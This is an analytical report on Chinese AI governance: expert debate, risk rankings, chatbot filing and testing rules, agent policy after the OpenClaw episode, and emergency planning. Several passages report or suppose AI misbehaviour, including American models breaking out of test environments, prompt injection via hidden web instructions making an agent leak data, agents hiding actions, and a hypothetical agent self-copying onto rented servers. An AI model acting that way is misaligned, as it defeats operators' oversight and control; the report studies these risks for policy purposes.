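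The state-backed Global Times replied the next day with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, the editors accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and exclude China from global governance. They added that shutting China out would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide, an argument that assumes the risk is real.

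China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, followed on 14 September with an editorial that called the three executives' statements a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors keen on American AI. The editorial also supported the planned safety talks between the two governments, and cooperation wherever neither country can manage the consequences alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes this conciliatory passage at length.

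When a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States, he objected to the portrayal of China as a threat. This was narrower than dismissing the proposal as fearmongering, which is how many foreign reports described the ministry's reply. In Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo condemns "fear-mongering". The Chinese wording, in a news flash from the business outlet Yicai, is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). He responded more mildly to the warnings of extinction the following day, saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, ETV Bharat reported.

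Chinese analysts criticized the executives' motives in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were turning a short-term advantage into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University said safety tests and outside audits could create such barriers because established companies can absorb the cost, while smaller and later entrants would struggle to. The article's reporters noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power.

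These critics have a point, since Amodei himself tied the slowdown to keeping ahead of China. But a company that would profit from a warning may still be right. Liu's argument about costs also applies to almost any safety rule, including China's own. The day China Daily attacked the executives, the standards committee TC260 published its own warning about self-improving AI.

The experts in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, take the suspicion further, claiming that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aim to contain China. If both slowing down and refusing to slow down count as containment, no American company's actions could disprove the claim.

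### Two attempts to rank the risks

Two documents give a better idea of prevailing expert opinion than any single speech. CAICT, the testing body under the industry ministry, published a 58-page safety report on 24 November 2025. According to ChinAI, its four authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. They rank risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. The table is based on Concordia AI's summary.

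| Priority | Severity, likelihood and maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Chatbots in certain industries leaking data |
| Medium to low | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
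| Low | Limited reach, or still at the proof-of-concept stage | Experimental uses in new fields |

Loss of control gets the highest score for severity but low scores on the other two criteria, so it ranks below chatbots that leak information. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. The assessment does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed those risks before.

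The ranking depends on a forecast made before American models broke out of their test environments in July 2026. Those incidents should raise the problem's likelihood and maturity under CAICT's own criteria. CAICT's testing has also covered loss of control inconsistently. The first version of its safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity in models, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations. CAICT brought loss of control back in early 2026.

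The second document is a November 2026 report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, CAICT and foreign universities. They divide the risks into five areas and judge how much harm each has done so far.

| Area | One of the examples | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|
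| Misuse and crime | Fake voices of senior American officials, used to gain access to accounts | Substantial and rising fast |
| Information integrity | A deepfake video claiming that an Irish presidential candidate had withdrawn | Substantial and spreading |
| Critical systems | Banks that depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models | Increasing |
| Social cognition and structure | Pupils who practised with an AI tutor and then did about 17 per cent worse in exams than pupils without one | Limited, but accumulating |
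| Catastrophic and existential | Models that crossed the boundaries of a test and affected real systems | Emerging, with potentially severe consequences |

The writers call the first three areas the most pressing, but they set priorities case by case, based on urgency and potential consequences. A risk is urgent if it is already doing harm, if it spreads quickly, or if people have little time to intervene. Its potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it.

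A phishing campaign is urgent but each case is limited, so it should be contained quickly. AI's effects on jobs are widespread but slow, so they call for monitoring. If a danger is both urgent and hard to reverse, developers should test for it before release, set limits on dangerous capabilities in advance, and keep the ability to take over or shut down the system. Routine management is enough for problems that are neither urgent nor far-reaching.

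CAICT treats low likelihood as a reason to give a risk less attention. Zeng does not use likelihood as a criterion, so a catastrophe that may never happen can still require action before a model goes into use. His report is stricter about superintelligence, recommending caution even in research until developers have established that it is safe and controllable. The report sets no numerical thresholds, so two regulators could put the same model in different categories.

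The documents suggest that experts generally accept loss of control as a real danger but put everyday harms first. It is less clear how far this view reaches the leadership. The same programme's November 2025 report warned of threats to "even human survival", but according to Concordia AI, the official accounts of that year's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

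### Is the real debate about control?

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, interprets these arguments as mainly a debate about control versus speed. In this account, the Party wants the whole economy to adopt AI quickly but fears that the spread of AI will weaken its command over information, data and society. Lee says Americans instead debate safety versus speed, or how fast models should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them.

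Lee's main evidence is Chen's essay. The minister began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown. Lee also finds the two sides in the bureaucracy, where the state security ministry and CAC favour control and the planning commission and industry ministry favour speed. The latter two are helping to carry out a state plan for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Companies have more reason to worry about a model giving a politically sensitive answer than about a distant catastrophe.

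What happened in 2023 fits this account well, because Beijing accepted some delay to gain control over content. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released the chatbots once the rules were in force.

There are also several reasons to doubt it. A state security minister's job is to protect the regime, so his essay would probably have started with that whatever other officials thought. A senior official at CAC, which is on Lee's "control" side, warns about models escaping from sandboxes. CAICT, which belongs to the ministry on the "speed" side, tests for loss of control. The Party's leaders called for AI safety supervision in July 2024 in a passage on public security and public safety. A specialist interviewed by the China Media Project took this to mean the safety of the public, not the control of content.

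The scientists fit the scheme even less well. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line and Huang's spear and shield are both claims about safety and speed. Lee acknowledges a small community concerned with frontier risks, but believes it has much less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Judging by who holds office, Lee is probably right. Lee's thesis is therefore a better guide to what the Chinese state will do than to what Chinese experts think.

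It also leaves out rivalry with the United States, which comes up in almost every statement on the subject. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, concluded that Beijing's safety concerns were rising but remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

### Reading experts who cannot speak freely

A Chinese expert who disagrees with the Party has good reason to keep quiet, and one who agrees may be repeating a message on instruction. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly suggests that experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, so what they choose to talk about there is some evidence of what they believe.

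By this rule, older statements are more credible. When Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, he took a position no Chinese leader had endorsed. Since Xi warned of loss of control in July 2026, repeating the phrase has been safe, and perhaps good for a career. The essay's author also suspects that some experts talk about AI safety to join a global class of far-sighted scientists, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say about it.

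Some foreigners suspect that Chinese talk of safety is meant to trick rivals into slowing down. According to the essay, this is unlikely because many of the speeches were given in Chinese to audiences in China and were not promoted abroad. The Global Times chose which analysts to quote attacking Amodei, so their agreement with its editorial line is weak evidence of how common that view is among researchers.

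Censorship also affects which dangers people discuss. Experts can talk publicly about deepfakes, job losses and even extinction, but criticizing the state's own use of AI for surveillance or censorship would be far riskier. Zeng calls military uses an important part of the subject but leaves them out of the report, saying its focus is elsewhere.

Anonymous surveys of AI researchers would avoid some of these problems. The nearest thing is a survey that the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published in 2024, but it cannot be used to measure researchers' views. It found that 85.3 per cent of respondents agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and about 6 per cent disagreed. Support was similar in an American poll in 2022, at 82 per cent, but another a few months later found only 55 per cent in favour of a federal agency for AI, so the wording of the question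 matters a great deal. The Chinese question did not cover which dangers people had in mind, and some respondents may have hesitated to say that their government should stay out of anything.

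## What must a company do by law before it offers an AI model in China?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the internet regulator, CAC. To do so, it must show that the chatbot responds acceptably to a long list of test questions, many of them political. China has no general AI law. The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which CAC and six other central bodies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect that August.

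If a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to put a general-purpose chatbot in the app stores, it faces several months of paperwork and testing.

### Two filings and a long report

The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company must file a service with regulators if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people. This wording comes from older internet rules, and regulators read it broadly enough to cover any chatbot open to the public.

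The start-up has to make two filings with confusingly similar names. The first, algorithm filing, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos or news items a person sees. The company describes its algorithm in an online system, attaches a self-assessment and waits up to 30 working days for a filing number. Algorithm filing is mostly disclosure. The second, model filing (大模型备案, *da moxing bei'an*), is much harder because officials also test the product.

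A company that builds its app on a model another company has already filed, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, needs only a simpler registration (登记, *dengji*) with the provincial regulator.

Our start-up, however, must write a security self-assessment. These reports run to more than 100 pages (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*) and cover the origin of the training data, the results of content tests and the plans for emergencies. Officials judge applications by a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The T marks the standard as recommended, so a company may in theory ignore it, but few would try because officials use it to judge their applications.

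Under the standard, the start-up must check each source of training data before collecting from it, and exclude any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff must then read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the collected data, at least 96 per cent of which must be acceptable. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of what it checks must be acceptable.

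### The exam

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The start-up writes its own test questions on these risks and draws random samples of those questions.

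| What the test measures | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable, across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

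Without the test in the last row, a cautious developer could pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything Chinese. Its question bank covers China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects, and the model has to respond to nearly all of the questions. The start-up therefore has to teach the model the official line on these subjects, or at least a harmless one.

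The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 on each of the other 14. The pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, so a model can pass despite doing badly on one risk. If the bank holds 2,000 questions and only 20 concern trade secrets, those make up one per cent of it, and a model could get every one of them wrong and still pass comfortably.

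### Review in Hangzhou and Beijing

The start-up sends its application to the Zhejiang office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with the self-assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for its data annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to CAC headquarters in Beijing for a second review. The Interim Measures set no deadline for either stage, and a company whose model gives bad answers may have to retrain it and try again.

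Sun reports that by the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing and another 435 applications had gone through the simpler registration. A year earlier, 302 services had completed filing. The procedure is slow for each applicant, but it has not kept the market small. CAC publishes the names of services that pass but not those that fail, so it is impossible to calculate a failure rate.

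Sun calls filing a "survival condition" and aptly compares it with film censorship. A film-maker submits a finished film, whereas an AI company must also account for what went into the model. Sun goes too far in writing that only firms that have filed exist, because a company can do a good deal of AI business without filing anything, as explained below.

### After the launch

Once the chatbot has its filing number, the start-up must show users that number. It must also offer a way to complain, protect what users type in, and take steps to keep children from relying on the service too heavily. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop generating it, remove it, fix the fault by retraining the model or by other means, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm at any time.

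The start-up can also end up in court. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, which has 24 articles. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) explains that judges needed the guidance because there was no AI law to apply. Judges are to apply the Civil Code and other existing laws.

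If the chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, that person can notify the company, with some initial evidence and proof of identity. Under Article 7 of the court's Opinions on AI disputes, the company is liable for the damage if it then fails to act promptly. A user who deliberately tricks the chatbot into defaming someone is liable too. Developers accused of copyright infringement may have to produce records of their training data, so the documents they wrote for CAC could also be useful in a lawsuit.

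Draft opinions on data rules from the National Data Administration, open for comment until 6 December 2026, would let a developer that had taken reasonable measures against harmful output cite them to reduce or avoid its liability. Under the draft, a company that discovered a legal defect in its training data after building a model could still keep rights in the model if it accepted responsibility for the defect.

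### Labels, fines and artificial companions

Three sets of rules have been added since the start-up's founders would first have read the Interim Measures.

From 1 September 2025, a company must **label AI-generated content** in a way people can see or hear. It must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Social media platforms must look for these hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user responsible for labelling it and keep a record for at least six months. Someone who wants to deceive can remove the hidden label by taking a screenshot, which doesn't keep the metadata.

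**The amended Cybersecurity Law**, in force from 1 January 2026, was the first national law in China to include provisions on AI governance. The new article commits the state to support basic AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, but it adds no step to our start-up's application. The changes to the penalties matter more to a company. Sun lists removal from app stores, fines and suspension of the service among the consequences of skipping or failing registration.

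**Human-like interactive services, from 15 July 2026.** These rules apply if the start-up gives its chatbot a personality and markets it as a friend or partner. Their main purpose is to prevent emotional dependence and protect vulnerable users. The draft CAC published in December 2025 gives an idea of the duties. Providers would have to remind people that they were talking to a machine, interrupt them after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use an AI companion.

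A policy and a planned mandatory standard for AI agents would also become relevant to the start-up once its chatbot began to book tickets or run software.

### What no one has to file

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore run an unfiled model for its own staff, and a developer can test a much more powerful one in its own laboratory without telling CAC. The exemption made sense when the main worry was what chatbots might say to the public. It looks harder to justify after the summer of 2026, when American models broke out of test environments before their release.

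Open weights are another gap. If our start-up only uploaded its model's weights to a website and ran no chatbot in China, it would not be offering a service in the ordinary sense of the Measures. Someone else who built a public chatbot on the weights would have to file. The big developers file because they run their own chatbots, but the version officials test may differ from the one people download abroad. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court also allows some exemption from liability for those who provide open-source code free of charge and have disclosed its functions and safety risks. The export controls proposed in October 2026 would address the release of weights separately.

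The hardest gap to fix is that none of the 31 risks specifically covers dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer networks or evading human control. An applicant might include a question about nerve gas under the heading for other illegal content, but no quota requires this. A 2024 technical document that preceded the national standard advised developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it set no test for these behaviors.

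The exam measures only what a model answers, so adding more questions would not by itself solve the problem. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one once somebody has removed its safeguards. Testing for that ability requires long practical tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. According to AI Safety in China's summary, CAICT acknowledged in its November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones are more concerned with compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

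### Who gets punished

The authorities enforce the rules, though the published cases concern fraud and indecency more than model safety. In June 2025 CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents. It has also penalised accounts that used AI to imitate public figures in misleading advertisements.

People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* describes two cases. In Taizhou, police detained a man surnamed Cao for using AI to fabricate a story about two officials punished for disciplinary violations. In Shanghai, a court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit, and they appealed.

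The Shanghai case should worry our founders most, because it shows that developers can go to prison for what their product generates. The offence in these cases was never a failure to test for dangerous abilities, which is unsurprising because the filing rules do not require such tests.

Filing is probably the more effective form of enforcement. A regulator that can keep a product off the market seldom needs to fine anyone, and the company has a strong reason to fix problems before it applies. The weakness is that the company writes the test questions, marks the answers and reports the score, and officials check only part of the result.

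### Does China need a general AI law?

In 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare an AI law, and legal scholars soon produced drafts of what it might contain. The best known is the Model Law from a team led by Zhou Hui, the scholar who wants a legal "safety valve". The Model Law would create a national AI authority and a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. Anyone would need a permit before developing or providing AI on the list, and all other AI would face lighter rules.

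A rival group, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in March 2024. The draft would place special duties on "critical AI", including AI used in vital infrastructure and foundation models above a certain size. The main disagreement is whether the state should approve dangerous systems in advance, which would add another wait before a start-up could launch, or let companies build them under closer supervision, which would mean more inspections after launch.

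Zhou believes China urgently needs a general AI law. He calls the present system a patchwork of lofty principles, rules for particular sectors and low-ranking regulations, with poor coordination and unclear authority. He also wants the law to stop AI from unduly expanding the power of both public and private bodies, which is a rather bold position for a Chinese legal scholar to publish.

Zhi Zhenfeng, his colleague at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would let courts and local governments gain experience before China passes a broad AI law. In the Legal Daily interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi defends China's "small, fast, flexible" rules so far. He argues that AI in hospitals has little in common with AI in cars, and that a law covering everything might end up as a set of empty principles. In October 2026, Xinhua's magazine Liaowang likewise presented local AI laws as a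 way to explore options for national rules.

Companies also complain about the current system. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports on a third draft law by scholars, this one from Zhejiang University, that responds to firms' objections to duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small businesses. Our start-up, with its two filings, would probably share these objections. They could count for or against a general law, which could either merge the procedures or add another layer.

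The State Council dropped the AI law from its plan in 2025 and replaced it with more general wording about the "healthy development" of AI. The government gave no public reason. AI Safety in China inferred that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but no longer urgent. Zhi's reasoning is probably close to the official one, since ministries could already regulate chatbots without a new law and the leadership was anxious not to slow the industry. The success of DeepSeek's R1 in January that year must have strengthened that concern.

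### The plan of November 2026

The idea of an AI law returned gradually in 2026. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March the head of the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation. By May the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was less definite, with the relevant bodies to do research and drafting and lawmakers to schedule a review depending on circumstances. In July a spokesman for the NDRC, the planning commission, spoke of speeding up an "AI law" by name, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

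On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said at a commission press conference on the new five-year plan that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. He said it would also improve the laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin reported his remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

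Foreign commentators, including Thorbecke (2026) in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, understood this as a plan for a law on the whole life cycle. In Caixin's version, however, "whole life cycle" applies to the standards and ethical guidelines, which may or may not be binding. The State Council's plan in May already included a promise of comprehensive legislation, in very similar words, so the November step was smaller than some headlines suggested.

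Wang said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). This would go beyond what the start-up does today, because the self-assessment a company writes for its filing goes to officials and is not made public. Wang also offered companies transition periods, compliance guidance and regulatory sandboxes for particular sectors, which suggests that the government expects complaints.

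Three days later the legislature's Standing Committee ended its session without adopting a general AI law. It passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's new international AI body, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Even Zhi, who is in no hurry for such a law, wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation when the time is right. If the drafters follow his advice, the Hangzhou start-up will still have to go through much the same procedure, but the requirement will have stronger legal force. Whether a laboratory would have to report a dangerous model it never offers to the public depends on whether the drafters include the phrase "whole life cycle" in the law and how they define it.

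## How does China handle AI agents, incidents and emergencies?

Companies in China file a chatbot with regulators before releasing it to the public. But in early 2026, Chinese officials had to deal with an AI agent, OpenClaw, that technology companies and local government offices were already using.

### OpenClaw and the lobster manual

OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own computers or on rented cloud servers. It can run system commands, open files, use other programs and keep working without further instructions. Plugins called "skills" give it more abilities. An agent with this much access may delete the wrong folder if it misunderstands a request, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

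Three agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw within about six weeks, according to Concordia AI. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data, and that some plugins were malicious. About a week later the Ministry of State Security published its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the claw in the software's name. The ministry also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

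The reach of the warnings is better documented than the spread of the software. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that central regulators also restricted OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. They quote CNCERT's warning that the agent might misunderstand its user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data", and call this a limited but real instance of an AI acting against its user's intent. CNCERT wrote only that this might happen, so its notice is weak evidence that it had happened. Most of the official warnings were about attackers, leaks and faulty software,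 which cybersecurity agencies have dealt with for decades.

The agencies then moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafted a guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, tested cloud platforms and collected good practices from them. Cloud companies are a sensible place to start because they can change the settings for all their customers at once, whereas nobody can recall open-source software from people's own machines.

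Some of this work had begun before OpenClaw became popular. Thirteen Chinese companies signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety in early February, and national standards for agents were in preparation. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed them up considerably.

The testing body CAICT published results in early 2026 for agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect, since the tests Chinese models must pass before release measure their answers rather than their actions.

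### The policy of May 2026

On 8 May CAC, the planning commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) jointly issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The definition covers OpenClaw as well as AI hospital assistants and programs that approve loans.

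The three agencies name "loss of operational control" as a risk but don't define it. The phrase comes at the end of a list, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. It could refer to an agent that an attacker has hijacked, one that has malfunctioned, or one that ignores its operators. The other items are mostly ordinary cybersecurity problems, so the phrase is weak evidence that the agencies had misaligned AI in mind.

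In the policy's passage on software tools, the agencies call for better ways to detect abnormal behaviour by agents, intervene in it, block it and recover from it. It is unclear who has to do this work, because the Chinese sentence, which the China newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation, has no grammatical subject. The sentence also sets no deadline or penalty. A Reuters report in The Standard describes the policy as requiring developers to improve these abilities, which is stronger than the text.

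The four steps still describe reasonably well what an operator needs. If an office agent starts sending customer files to an unknown address, monitoring software should detect the unusual traffic, and an employee should be able to pause the agent and question the task. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the company withdraws the agent's access. Recovery is the hardest step, because the company can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot take back a file the agent has already sent.

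On decisions, the policy is more specific. Developers are to separate three kinds:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions the agent may make by itself

Even for the last kind, users keep the right to know what the agent has decided and the final say over it. Geopolitechs lists practical questions this raises, such as whether an agent may pay a bill, delete files or approve a loan without asking. The agencies have left for later the decision about which actions belong in which group. The right to a final say would mean little for payments and deletions unless they were in one of the first two groups, because an agent could act in seconds and leave a result that nobody can reverse.

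The policy also grades agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors, CAC and the relevant ministry will decide which uses to permit, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mostly on companies to assess themselves and on platforms to police their own users. General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw are hard to classify this way, because the same agent can sort someone's holiday photos and open a ministry's files.

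Geopolitechs sums up the official approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts find American fears of runaway agents exaggerated, because those scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and switch it off.

That was a fair answer in May, but it depends on the restrictions holding, and the American breakouts in July showed that they may not. Wang Lihong, the CAC official who warned about such escapes in September, worried about agents such as OpenClaw mainly because attackers could take them over and turn them into "covert accomplices", according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*.

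### A mandatory standard, due in late 2027

The clearest legal step so far is a plan for a mandatory national standard, "Basic Security Requirements for the Application of Agents". It is the first of 29 projects in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice of 27 June. Most of the others are for machinery. CAC is responsible for the agent standard, and TC260 will manage the technical work. China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT have 18 months to draft it, so the text is due around the end of 2027.

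According to a July report carried by Xinhua, the standard will apply to agents offered to the public and must mainly address information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. The drafters are supposed to turn these into requirements that a laboratory can test, which would give regulators a legal basis for deciding which agents may enter the market. Developers will have to follow this standard, whereas the one for chatbots is formally only a recommendation.

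Departure from intent (意图偏离) is the item closest to what AI safety researchers call misalignment. The drafters could test whether an agent books the train its user asked for, or whether it hides its actions when an instruction conflicts with its goal. Only the second test would catch the behaviour TC260 described in its September framework.

A more serious weakness is that the standard, as outlined in July, would cover only public products. Like the filing rules, it would not apply to an agent that a developer is still testing in-house.

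Meanwhile, standards bodies are producing a good deal of voluntary guidance:

- AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report by a major standards body that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.
- In June China released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and call on outside tools, according to Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*.
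- On 1 July TC260 issued guidelines on using agents securely, from the first assessment to decommissioning, as the trade group USITO notes in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. They appear to be the finished version of the guide to OpenClaw, extended to agents in general.
- At the end of July TC260 asked for comments on a draft about contacts between agents. It recommends identity checks, access controls and secure communication, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

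Agent identity matters because investigators need to know whose agent damaged a system. China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers and specific rules on agents, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan does not yet explain how an agent would prove its identity or its authority to act for someone. If the state meets its target of 90 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2030, up from 40 per cent in 2025, agents may be almost everywhere within about two years of the mandatory standard's completion.

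### AI beside earthquakes and epidemics

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

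The inference is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. Data security is on the same list, and a data leak can be serious without killing anyone. The plan also uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Still, the entry gives emergency planners a reason to think about AI, and they already have a well-practised system to use. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which the authorities have applied to natural disasters, industrial accidents and public health.

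TC260 adapted these phases to generative AI in guidelines drafted in December 2024 and completed in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, borrowed from a general cybersecurity standard, and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden back doors in models. TC260 recommends that providers monitor inputs and outputs automatically in real time, prepare for incidents, respond to them quickly and review their response afterwards.

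The guidelines are useful for a company whose chatbot leaks data or starts producing illegal material. They help much less with an AI system that escapes control, because they mention frontier risks only briefly, as AI Safety in China notes.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want to fill this gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. For example, the company must decide how to protect the weights and whom to inform before tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The researchers compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The table gives some of their proposals for each phase.

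| Phase | What developers and officials would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set danger thresholds with safeguards attached; open a direct channel between frontier developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous abilities; have computing providers watch for AI that copies itself |
| Response and rescue | Suspend access to the model, including inside the company; report the incident |
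| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

### A breakout on a Friday night

Suppose a developer in Beijing finds that an unreleased agent has left its test environment and is copying itself onto rented servers.

No official trigger would have required the company to prepare for this. The national standard for chatbots includes no test for abilities such as self-copying. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed voluntary warning levels for dangerous abilities. TC260's guidelines would help staff grade the incident, but the committee wrote them for providers of AI services, and this agent is not yet a service.

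**Reporting** is better covered. Chinese law already requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents, so officials would probably hear about it if the agent broke into someone else's system. They might not hear about a near miss that the company contained on its own. The direct channel in the table is still a proposal, and the incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 is between governments.

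American and European rules are more specific about AI than China's. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

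**Shutting the agent down** would first fall to the company's engineers and the cloud providers, who can cut off its access and its servers. CNCERT could give technical help, and CAC and the police could step in. In the spring regulators quickly restricted an agent across the state sector, but they were giving orders to organisations the state controls, and the software's users were not trying to hide it. Stopping an agent that was spreading across private clouds would require several agencies to act together within hours, and it is unclear which would be in charge. In a severe case the decision would probably go up to the Party leadership, which has the authority but would depend on others to explain what was happening.

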